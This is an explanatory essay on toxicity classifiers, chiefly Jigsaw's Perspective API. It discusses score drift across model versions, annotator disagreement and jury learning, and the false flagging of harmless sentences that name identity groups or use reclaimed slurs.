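### The same text with a new score

Jigsaw had to retrain its models from time to time to keep up with new slang and correct mistakes. But users could not stay on an earlier version, and Jigsaw told them it couldn't announce every change.

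In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the consequences by rescoring old texts. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue a piece of text in a toxic way. The dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, each split into a prompt and a continuation. A prompt counted as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

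In February 2023 the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% drop, although their counts give 46%. Around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Only about 5,000 of the 25,000 full sentences that had been in the top quarter of the scale remained there.

Many of the changes were clearly improvements. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" had scored 0.87 in 2020 and now scored 0.01. The opening of a sentence about arthropods went from 0.84 to 0.11, while a prompt containing the word "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. The newer model was less likely to score foreign names as toxic and better at detecting swear words inside longer words. But a language model tested in 2023 would look less toxic than one tested in 2020 even if the two had written identical text.

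This had already happened in HELM, a public Stanford benchmark that compares language models on many tasks. For its toxicity test, each model continues 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scores the results. HELM's maintainers scored each model when they added it and kept the old scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic continuations changed for 13 of them, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first is the least toxic. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its result stayed at 10.1%. The top models hardly moved and most of the differences were small, but the benchmark was only about six months old.

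Comparisons of detoxification methods ran into the same problem. Researchers often copied an older method's results from its paper and scored only their own method's output. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of one method, UDDIA, a few months after its publication. They took the highest toxicity score among 25 attempts at each prompt, and the average of these scores fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text was the same. A new method could look that much better than an old one just because it was scored later. They recommend rescoring all the text in a comparison at the same time and recording the date. Others can rescore the text only if researchers publish what their models wrote.

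### One tool at every stage

Rescoring makes comparisons fair, but it can't reveal errors that the current version of Perspective still makes. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such errors became hard to see because researchers used Perspective at several stages of the same work. These researchers used its scores as labels to train new classifiers, removed what it flagged from the training data of language models, and then graded the results with it. This evaluation is circular because the same tool shapes what a system learns and measures how well the system has learned it.

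The football club shows how an error could go unnoticed. Suppose that in 2020 a developer had removed every text scoring above 0.8 from a training corpus. The filter would have deleted sentences about Semen Padang, and a model trained on the rest would have known less about the club and mentioned it less often. If the same version of Perspective had then judged the model, its toxicity score would have improved slightly because it wrote fewer sentences about the club. The developer would have concluded that the filter removed toxic text and that the model produced less of it, and both conclusions would have been partly wrong. Anyone who read a sample of the deleted sentences would have noticed the error immediately.

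The football club example is harmless, but the argument matters more for errors that fall on particular groups of people, because a filter would remove their writing and the evaluation would count its absence as a success. Hartmann and colleagues support the claim with examples of how researchers used the tool, but leave measuring how much the loop amplifies errors to later work. Using one classifier for both filtering and evaluation still shows whether the filter reduced the kind of text that the classifier flags. To find out whether it reduced harm, a developer needs a judge that had no part in the filtering, such as people who read the output.

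### What Jigsaw published

Much of this criticism was possible because Jigsaw was unusually open. It published research papers, code, several large datasets and a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for and how well it performs. One dataset, Civil Comments, contains almost two million comments. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw later added the individual answers of almost 9,000 annotators so that others could study disagreements that a single label doesn't show. Jigsaw also reported that its own early model scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and then held a public competition to reduce the problem.

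Rieder and Skop judged in 2021 that Perspective disclosed much more than large platforms usually do, and that open access to its scores let outsiders look for biases themselves. But they also found that the only public model card covered the English toxicity model, and that the full composition of that model's training data was never clear. Conversation AI explained that some contributors did not want their comments released. Outsiders could therefore measure a bias but had little chance of tracing it to the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. Hartmann and colleagues also object to Perspective, but warn against concluding that it was worse than competitors that published nothing.

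### The closure

In 2021, Rieder and Skop asked, "What if Google decides to stop the project altogether?" Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026. It says that AI capabilities have evolved, that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and that its own mission has moved on to new challenges. It will not help users migrate to another service, though it notes that Perspective has inspired various other tools.

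Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each request, since Perspective gives no version number. The archive contains the scores and an identifier for each text, but users have to get the texts themselves from the original datasets. Researchers can use it to compare a future classifier with Perspective on the same material or to check how scores have drifted since 2020. It has no scores for new text, so a language model released in 2027 will have no Perspective results to compare with the old ones. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines, which would let researchers score new text.

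## Whose judgement do the labels record?

A toxicity label summarises several people's answers, so it depends on who those people were and how the developer combined what they said. Suppose ten annotators, three of them deaf, read a joke about deaf people. All three deaf annotators call it toxic, and so does one of the seven hearing annotators.

| How the developer combines the answers | Label |
|---|---|
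| Majority vote | Not toxic (4 of 10) |
| Mean | 0.4 |
| Deaf annotators only | Toxic (3 of 3) |
| Hearing annotators only | Not toxic (1 of 7) |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but a classifier trained on many labels like the first would learn to classify jokes of this kind as harmless, and one trained on labels like the third would learn to classify them as harmful. The mean partly reflects the disagreement but doesn't show that it is between deaf and hearing people.

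The label also depends on chance, because few projects pay for ten opinions. If the developer had picked five of these ten people at random, there would have been about a 26% chance that most of them said "toxic".

### Who calls more comments toxic?

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the largest survey of such differences, researchers recruited 17,280 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and asked each to rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five chose the same rating for only 15% of the comments. The researchers had picked more comments of the kind people dispute, so people would probably disagree less about ordinary ones.

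They then estimated how each trait changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant. People who said religion was very important to them had 1.84 times the odds of people who said it was unimportant, the largest ratio in the study. For LGBTQ+ participants the ratio was 1.64. If an otherwise similar participant who wasn't LGBTQ+ had a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an LGBTQ+ participant would have about a 41% chance. Having been a target of toxic content multiplied the odds by 1.48, while having seen it aimed at others multiplied them by 0.78. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority made little difference (1.13), and men and women didn't differ significantly.

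These ratios describe how many comments people flag. They don't show whether religious and LGBTQ+ participants objected to the same ones.

The researchers also asked participants whether they personally wanted to see each comment, and tested how well Perspective could predict their answers. With one threshold for everyone, it was right 37% of the time. With a separate threshold for each person, average accuracy rose to 68%, which the researchers report as an 86% improvement. They call this personalised tuning, though only the threshold varied between people and each comment's score stayed the same.

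The real benefit is probably much smaller. At the common threshold, only 35% of the flags were correct, so a filter that flagged nothing would have been more accurate. The researchers also appear to have measured each personal threshold on the same 20 or so comments they used to choose it. If someone had objected to none of the comments, the researchers set that person's threshold to the maximum, which almost guarantees a perfect result.

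Thresholds for whole groups helped far less. Separate thresholds by age improved accuracy by about 21% at best, thresholds by LGBTQ+ status did not improve it, and thresholds by race made it slightly worse. LGBTQ+ participants flagged more comments on average, but that average did not help much in predicting what any one of them wanted to see.

### Identity and belief

Members of a group disagree with each other, so Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured people's beliefs as well as their identities. In their first study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in AAE and five with swearing. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post had ratings from two Black annotators, two white conservatives and two white liberals.

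Participants also completed a standard psychological scale of racist beliefs, which covers resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. In the first study, the higher people scored on this scale, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Annotators' own race mattered less, with Black annotators rating the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 on average and white annotators rating it 3.59.

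The results for AAE were much weaker. People with higher scores for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist, with a correlation of 0.09, and no more likely to call them offensive. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, which is about 33% for the anti-Black posts and under 1% for the AAE posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) and the summary of the original paper both mention the two findings side by side, so a reader could easily take them to be equally strong.

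In the second study, conservatives rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist. But Black and white annotators did not differ reliably in their ratings of AAE in either study, although Sap and colleagues had expected them to. Only about 80 of the 641 people in the first study were Black, so it could have missed a modest difference. Annotators' judgements of AAE also depend on what they know about a post. Sabadin and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to call it offensive.

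Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they call this part of the work a pilot. The result is a reason to ask who labelled Perspective's training data, but Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw never documented its annotators' demographics.

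### Asking the people a comment is about

If annotators mirrored the American population, about 13% would be African American. A random group of five would include no African Americans almost half the time, and would be mostly African American only about 2% of the time. A developer who wants African Americans' views has to recruit African American annotators specifically.

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw had a contractor recruit three pools of annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ Americans, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. The researchers had chosen two thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two identity groups.

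The pools hardly differed on average. The LGBTQ pool was slightly more likely than the control pool to call a comment toxic, and the African American pool showed no significant difference. The African American pool was more likely to label comments as threats or identity attacks but less likely to label them as insults. The contractor had picked the raters who did best on a test with set answers, which may have favoured those who already shared Jigsaw's view of toxicity.

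The averages hide disagreements in both directions. For about 12% of the comments, a specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of these differences are due to chance, since any two sets of five people will sometimes differ. But 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched exactly. The examples below are among the most extreme.

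| Comment | Pool from the group | Called toxic by that pool | Called toxic by the control pool | Perspective score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that a news story left out that the killer was black and the victims white | African American | 100% | 0% | 0.38 |
| Complains that Republicans tolerate insults to Black and Hispanic people but not to white women | African American | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
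| Calls homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour | LGBTQ | 100% | 0% | 0.74 |
| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." | LGBTQ | 0% | 80% | 0.50 |

The control pool missed two insinuations about a group and objected to two comments that criticised prejudice or expressed concern for its targets. A classifier trained only on that pool's answers would tend to miss harmful comments and flag acceptable ones.

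Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on each pool's labels to see if the difference carried over. On HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences, the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the control pool's model and 71% for the African American pool's. On ordinary Civil Comments the order reversed, with 87% for the LGBTQ pool's model, 90% for the control pool's and 91% for the African American pool's. Neither specialised pool's model beat the control pool's on both tests. The Civil Comments test is also poorly suited to this question, because its correct answers come from annotators who were not selected by identity. A model that had learned a minority's view would score lower there whenever that view differed from the majority's.

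### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on what the developer asked annotators to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own opinions, as they would in a survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, they apply one rule whether or not they agree with it. If the ten people who read the joke had descriptive guidelines, the four-to-six split is a finding about their opinions. If they had prescriptive ones, some of them misapplied the rule or the rule doesn't cover the case.

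To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 British annotators. They chose tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset on which the original annotators had disagreed. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a one-sentence definition.

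They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate at which pairs of annotators agree, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. In the first group, pairs agreed 74% of the time. But people often agree by chance when most answers are the same, and the reported figures imply a chance rate of about 67%. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.2.

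| Guidelines | Pairs who agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed criteria | 94% | 0.78 |
| One-sentence definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The one-sentence definition did not make people agree more. Perspective's public definition is about as short, so annotators working from something like it probably relied on their own views.

Detailed guidelines suit a company that needs a classifier to enforce its content policy. Because they are written down, outsiders can also read them and object. But a rule can be bad even if annotators agree on how to apply it, and 20 people can consistently apply a definition that overlooks a whole group. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline each label rests on. Anyone disputing a label could then see whether the annotators had misread the guideline or the guideline itself was flawed.

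Descriptive labels are better for finding out which comments divide people, or how users would receive a classifier's decisions. They need many more annotators, since five people can't represent a population, and it's hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless click. Röttger and colleagues complain that many datasets suit neither purpose because their creators never chose between descriptive and prescriptive labelling. Their examples include Davidson and colleagues' dataset and Waseem and Hovy's, in which some of the eleven labelling criteria ask for a personal judgement, such as whether a hashtag is "problematic".

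### Predicting each annotator separately

A developer with descriptive labels still needs a single decision about each new comment. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) suggests training a model to predict each annotator's label, then taking a vote among the predictions, instead of combining the annotators' labels before training.

The first part of their model, shared across all annotators, turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. A separate small layer for each annotator then uses those numbers to predict that person's answer. Training on a post adjusts the shared part and only the layers of the annotators who labelled it, so every annotator's predictions benefit from every post through the shared part. The model labels a new post by taking a vote across the predictions from all the layers.

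They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, usually three to a post. The new model had an F1 score of 59.5 against the original majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on those labels. The gain came from fewer false positives. About 59% of the new model's flags were correct, up from 50%, but it caught 60% of the hateful posts, down from 69%.

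Davani and colleagues suggest that the method works because majority labels are less consistent than each person's own answers. For example, two posts may contain the same phrase, and one may be labelled hateful only because three stricter people happened to read it. The results were mixed when they used the method to detect emotions in Reddit posts, partly because some of the 82 annotators had labelled too few posts for the model to learn their habits.

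The predicted votes also show how divided people are likely to be, and they tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. A platform could send posts with close votes to a human moderator. But the predictions can be wrong. Everyone who labelled the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hateful, while only eight of the 18 simulated annotators did.

Training a separate layer for each annotator takes a lot of computation when a dataset has thousands of them, and most public datasets don't include individual answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the computation by clustering annotators who tend to agree and modelling each cluster. It reports better results than using majority labels or modelling each annotator separately. However, the clusters need not match social groups, so a minority may not have one of its own.

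Postponing the vote doesn't help a minority win it either. If a model perfectly predicted how each of the ten people who read the joke would label it, the result would still be four to six. Predicting their labels separately only lets the developer count the votes differently.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system around that option, using the ratings from the 17,280-person survey. It decides on a comment in four steps:

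1. The developer fills 12 seats by characteristic, for example six women and six men, or four Black jurors and eight from any group.
2. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the comment from 0 to 4. It works much as a film service predicts ratings, using the text, the person's traits and the person's past answers.
3. The system draws many juries at random that fit the developer's description, and averages the 12 predicted ratings in each.
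4. The verdict is the median of those averages, so a few badly predicted jurors can't decide the outcome.

When jury learning predicted individual ratings of comments it had not seen, it was off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which gives one answer for everybody. The ordinary classifier's error was largest for Black annotators, at 1.12 points, compared with 0.83 for Asian annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, nearly closing the gap between the two groups.

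Most of the improvement came from information about the individual. A version given only people's group traits had an error of 0.81, so the traits account for less than a third of the gain. This fits the survey's finding that thresholds for groups helped little. Yet developers usually fill the jury seats by group. Two jurors with the same traits can vote differently, which is partly why jurors are drawn at random repeatedly.

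Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 volunteer moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the pool of annotators behind the ordinary classifier. Using them changed 14% of the classifier's decisions, so a jury's composition matters in practice. It is harder to say whether the new decisions were better, because there was no agreed right answer to compare them with.

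### Who picks the jury?

One objection is that this only moves the decision to whoever selects the jury. Suppose deaf jurors always call the joke about deaf people toxic, and one in seven hearing jurors does. A jury of 12 with four deaf members would produce about five votes for "toxic", and the joke would stay up. With six deaf members there would be about seven votes, and it would come down. A developer who knew this could select a jury to get the verdict they wanted.

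Gordon and colleagues largely accept this. They hold developers responsible for deciding whose views a classifier follows, and they call their method progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". Davani and colleagues similarly worry that if developers using their model weighted annotators differently to match the majority more closely, the people who dissent most would lose what influence they had.

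The objection is sound, but it also applies to majority voting. The ordinary classifier's annotators were in effect a jury that was 74% White, and its make-up depended on who signed up for paid tasks on Mechanical Turk. Jury learning at least records the jury's composition, and it can also calculate the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If a platform published both, its users could see how far a decision depended on the choice of jurors. Otherwise, they would know no more than they do under majority voting.

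A harder problem is that developers can choose jurors only by traits the dataset records. Annotators reported their race, religion, politics and several other traits in the survey, but not their dialect. A developer worried about AAE would have to choose Black jurors and hope they judge it more accurately, but Sap and colleagues found no reliable difference between Black and white annotators in judging AAE. A jury chosen by race might therefore flag AAE about as often as the majority does.

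## Why do sentences that name a group score as toxic?

A classifier can learn to flag harmless sentences even if its annotators labelled every comment correctly. Jigsaw's early model, for example, flagged "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the fault to the mix of comments in the training data. People often attack gay people online or use "gay" as an insult, so the word was much more common in toxic comments than in the rest. The model learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. This is a spurious correlation, because the word is associated with toxicity in the training data but isn't what makes a comment toxic.

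Other words had the same effect as "gay." Vasserman's *Conversation—AI*, a Jigsaw slide presentation, gives three scores from a model trained without correction. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, a sentence explaining that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation scored 0.52, and a one-line definition of a Muslim scored 0.46. At Coral's default threshold of 0.8, anyone who posted the film festival sentence would have received a warning.

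### How a word becomes evidence

Dixon and colleagues trained their model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They made a list of 51 identity terms and compared how often the terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below estimates how many of the comments containing each term were toxic, based on these frequencies and the share of toxic comments in their test data (9.6%).

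| Term | Share of toxic comments that contain it | Share of all comments that contain it | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

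For "gay", the calculation is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 0.58. The estimates for the rarest terms are rough, because small rounding errors in their frequencies change the result a lot.

A simple classifier with invented numbers shows what happens next. Suppose 10% of all comments are toxic, but 60% of the comments that contain a certain identity term are. The classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in a comment and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The total is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that a comment is toxic divided by the chance that it isn't:

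Average comment: ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.2

Average comment with the term: ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.4

If the classifier attributes the whole difference to the term, the term's weight is about 2.6. The classifier then adds that amount to the score of every comment containing the term, regardless of the comment's other words.

| Score without the term | Score with the term |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 |
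| 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 |

A friendly comment that would score 0.02 without a group's name stays below most thresholds when the name is added, but a slightly irritable one that would score 0.3 rises above 0.8.

In practice the weight would probably be smaller, because toxic comments that contain the term often contain rude words too, and the model would give some of the weight to those. Dixon and colleagues used a more sophisticated model, a neural network that could learn from combinations of words, for example that "gay" after "I am a" is usually harmless. But a network learns such distinctions only when missing them causes errors in training, and the data had too few harmless comments with the term to cause many errors. The shortness of sentences like "I am a gay man" added to the problem, because toxic comments also tend to be short.

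A classifier may make fewer mistakes overall if it treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, since a comment containing the word on Wikipedia's discussion pages was about six times as likely to be toxic as an average one. But people who write harmless comments containing the word are then more likely to have them wrongly flagged. The pattern also may not hold elsewhere. On a forum for gay people, nearly every comment containing the word could be harmless.

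Dixon and colleagues distinguish a model's unintended bias from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. If a site deletes every comment above a threshold, people will find it hard to discuss anything that involves the word "gay". If moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, they will publish harmless comments containing "gay" sooner, and people writing about other things will wait longer.

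### Measuring the error

Dixon and colleagues tested their model on sets of sentences that differed only in the identity term. They wrote harmless templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and toxic ones such as "I hate all [term]", then filled each template with every term. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. A classifier that ignored the identity terms would make the same errors for every term.

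To measure how far the model fell short of this, they compared the false positive rate (FPR) for each term with the rate for all terms together, and added up the differences:

False positive gap = Σ |FPR − FPR for the term|

If the overall false positive rate is 10% and the rate for "gay" is 40%, "gay" adds 0.3 to the false positive gap. The false negative gap is calculated the same way. Both gaps only compare terms with each other, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless sentences for every term would have a false positive gap of zero. Both gaps also depend on the threshold for labeling a sentence toxic.

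*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures that need no threshold. Three of them use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is the expected result of random scores.

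An ordinary AUC can miss the problem. In the invented example, a harmless comment scores 0.1 and a toxic one 0.5, and adding the identity term raises them to 0.6 and 0.93. The toxic comment scores higher than the harmless one when both contain the term and when neither does. But the harmless comment with the term (0.6) scores higher than the toxic comment without it (0.5), so any threshold low enough to flag that toxic comment also flags the harmless one. Borkan and colleagues therefore calculate three AUCs for each group, which differ in whether the harmless and toxic comments come from those that mention the group or those that don't.

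| Measure | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The classifier can't tell toxic from harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Mention the group | Don't mention it | Over-flagging |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Don't mention the group | Mention it | Under-protection |

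"Positive" here means toxic, and "background" means all comments that don't mention the group. In the invented example, only the BPSN AUC would reveal the problem.

### Adding harmless examples

To try to correct the error, Dixon and colleagues changed the mix of training comments by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. For each term, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples down to the average for the whole dataset, separately for texts of different lengths. By the frequencies above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200 passages. They assumed that the added passages were not toxic, and a check of 1,000 found that this was true of 99.5%.

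They trained each version of the model ten times. As a control, they also trained a version with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages.

| | Original model | Random passages added | Passages with the terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive gap | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| False negative gap | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on the template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

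The false positive gap shrank by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the terms rather than the extra text. The published sums exceed 51, the maximum for a single model with 51 terms, so they presumably cover all ten training runs. In that case, the average difference per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, so most of the gap remained.

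Jigsaw then used the method in Perspective, and Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of its toxicity model with the sixth. On the template sentences, the BPSN AUC improved sharply for the worst-affected terms:

| Term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The first version scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence about another group more than half the time. The other two AUCs were at least 0.94 in both versions for every term that Borkan and colleagues list, so the errors were mostly harmless sentences that scored too high.

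But harmless sentences with these terms still scored higher than other harmless sentences. Judging from Borkan and colleagues' figures, harmless sentences with "gay" scored higher in 98% of comparisons with the first version and 97% with the sixth. The remaining difference matters most at low thresholds, such as when a filter keeps only training text that scores below 0.1.

The word "bisexual" was less common in toxic Wikipedia comments than in the others, but Perspective's first version scored harmless sentences containing it as more toxic than other harmless sentences 85% of the time, and the sixth version did so 91% of the time. One likely reason is that only about 40 of the Wikipedia comments contained the word, too few for a model to learn much about it. The model may have scored it like "gay" and "lesbian", which appear in similar contexts.

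### Real comments

Template sentences are much simpler than what people write, so Borkan and colleagues also used 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a platform for reader comments that closed in 2017, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. Annotators labelled every comment for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, also recorded which groups the comment mentioned. They could therefore include phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity terms would miss. About 8% of all comments were labelled toxic, compared with 15% of those that mentioned men and 28% of those that mentioned gay people.

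On comments shorter than 100 characters, the sixth version did better than the first for most groups. Jigsaw had added most of its new examples at these lengths, because the imbalance was greatest there. Results didn't improve for Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw hadn't added harmless examples. On comments of all lengths, the two versions hardly differed. Tests on real comments also showed more bias than the templates had. Both versions most overrated the toxicity of harmless comments that named certain groups, including Black, gay and Jewish people, who are often abused online.

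Developers can rebalance only the words they think to check, and a list of identity terms would not include singers' names. Yet *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports a toxicity score of 0.90 for "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 for "I hate Rihanna".

### The 2019 competition

More than 3,000 teams entered Jigsaw's competition to build a less biased classifier from the Civil Comments data. The scoring code is now part of MLE-bench, a benchmark that uses past competitions to test AI systems. It covers nine groups and gives a quarter of the score to the overall AUC and a quarter to each of the three AUCs for groups. To combine the nine groups' results, it uses an average that gives extra weight to the lowest:

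M = [ (m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) / 9 ]^(−1/5)

Here each m is one group's AUC. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91 but M is 0.83. A team therefore couldn't easily offset one group's low AUC with small gains for the others.

The winners used BERT, a Google language model that interprets each word using the words around it. In training, they also gave extra weight to some comments depending on which groups the comments mentioned. Detoxify's developers later used the same data, but as Hartmann and colleagues point out, they warn in the documentation that the package may score swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent, and may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

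### When the identity term is a slur

Rebalancing is fairly easy for "gay" because Wikipedia contains thousands of harmless sentences with the word, but it contains far fewer in which someone uses a slur affectionately for a friend. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested how classifiers handle such sentences, along with 28 other kinds of hateful and harmless text. They wrote 3,728 short examples after reviewing earlier research and interviewing staff at 16 organisations, most of which monitor online hate.

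The table gives the percentage of sentences that each of four classifiers labeled correctly. Two are BERT models, one trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and the other on Founta and colleagues'. The other two are Perspective's identity attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool.

| Type of sentence | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
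|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise for a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hateful swearing | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Reclaimed slur | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hateful slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |

SiftNinja's perfect scores mean little, because it classified almost everything as harmless and detected only 9% of the hateful sentences. It still flagged four out of five reclaimed slurs, so it was probably reacting to particular words.

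The Perspective test took place in December 2020, well after Jigsaw had begun rebalancing. On templates that differed only in the group they named, Perspective was about 80% accurate for each of seven groups, so a comparison between groups would have shown almost no bias. But it still marked nearly half of the sentences praising a group, such as "I love [group]", as identity attacks.

Every classifier did well on harmless swearing and badly on reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. Alternatively, the classifiers may have separated hateful from harmless swearing by relying on identity terms. The hateful sentences with swearing name a group, while the harmless examples that Röttger and colleagues give, such as "I wish someone could get me the f*** out of here", don't. The BERT model trained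 on Davidson and colleagues' tweets fits this explanation, since it handled the swearing well but flagged almost 80% of the neutral mentions of a group.

The results for reclaimed slurs come from only 81 sentences with five slurs, and vary greatly by slur. Perspective got none of the 19 sentences with the n-word right, but 11 of the 15 with "b*tch". The totals imply that it also got 12 of the 15 with "queer" right. Rebalancing may have helped with "queer", which was on Jigsaw's list of terms and has many harmless uses in print. But the BERT model trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets got 11 of the same 15 right without rebalancing. The evidence is also limited to English, because *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten other languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs, and most of those languages have no direct equivalents. Newer models haven't solved the problem, as a small guard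 model released in 2025 still flagged about half of the English sentences in Sabadin and colleagues' test.

More training examples can help only when the harmless text differs from the hateful text. Suppose people post the same greeting, which contains a slur, 30 times to friends and 70 times as an insult. A classifier given only the text has to give all 100 posts the same score. A site can flag all of them and silence the friends, or flag none and let the insults through. Adding harmless examples could lower the score, but it couldn't separate the two uses.

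### Drag queens and white nationalists

The problem affects a whole style of conversation as well as single words. Some linguists describe how LGBTQ people use "mock impoliteness", playful insults that help them cope with hostility. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) examined whether automated tools mistake this for abuse, using Perspective to compare tweets by prominent American drag queens with tweets by white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of the white nationalists.

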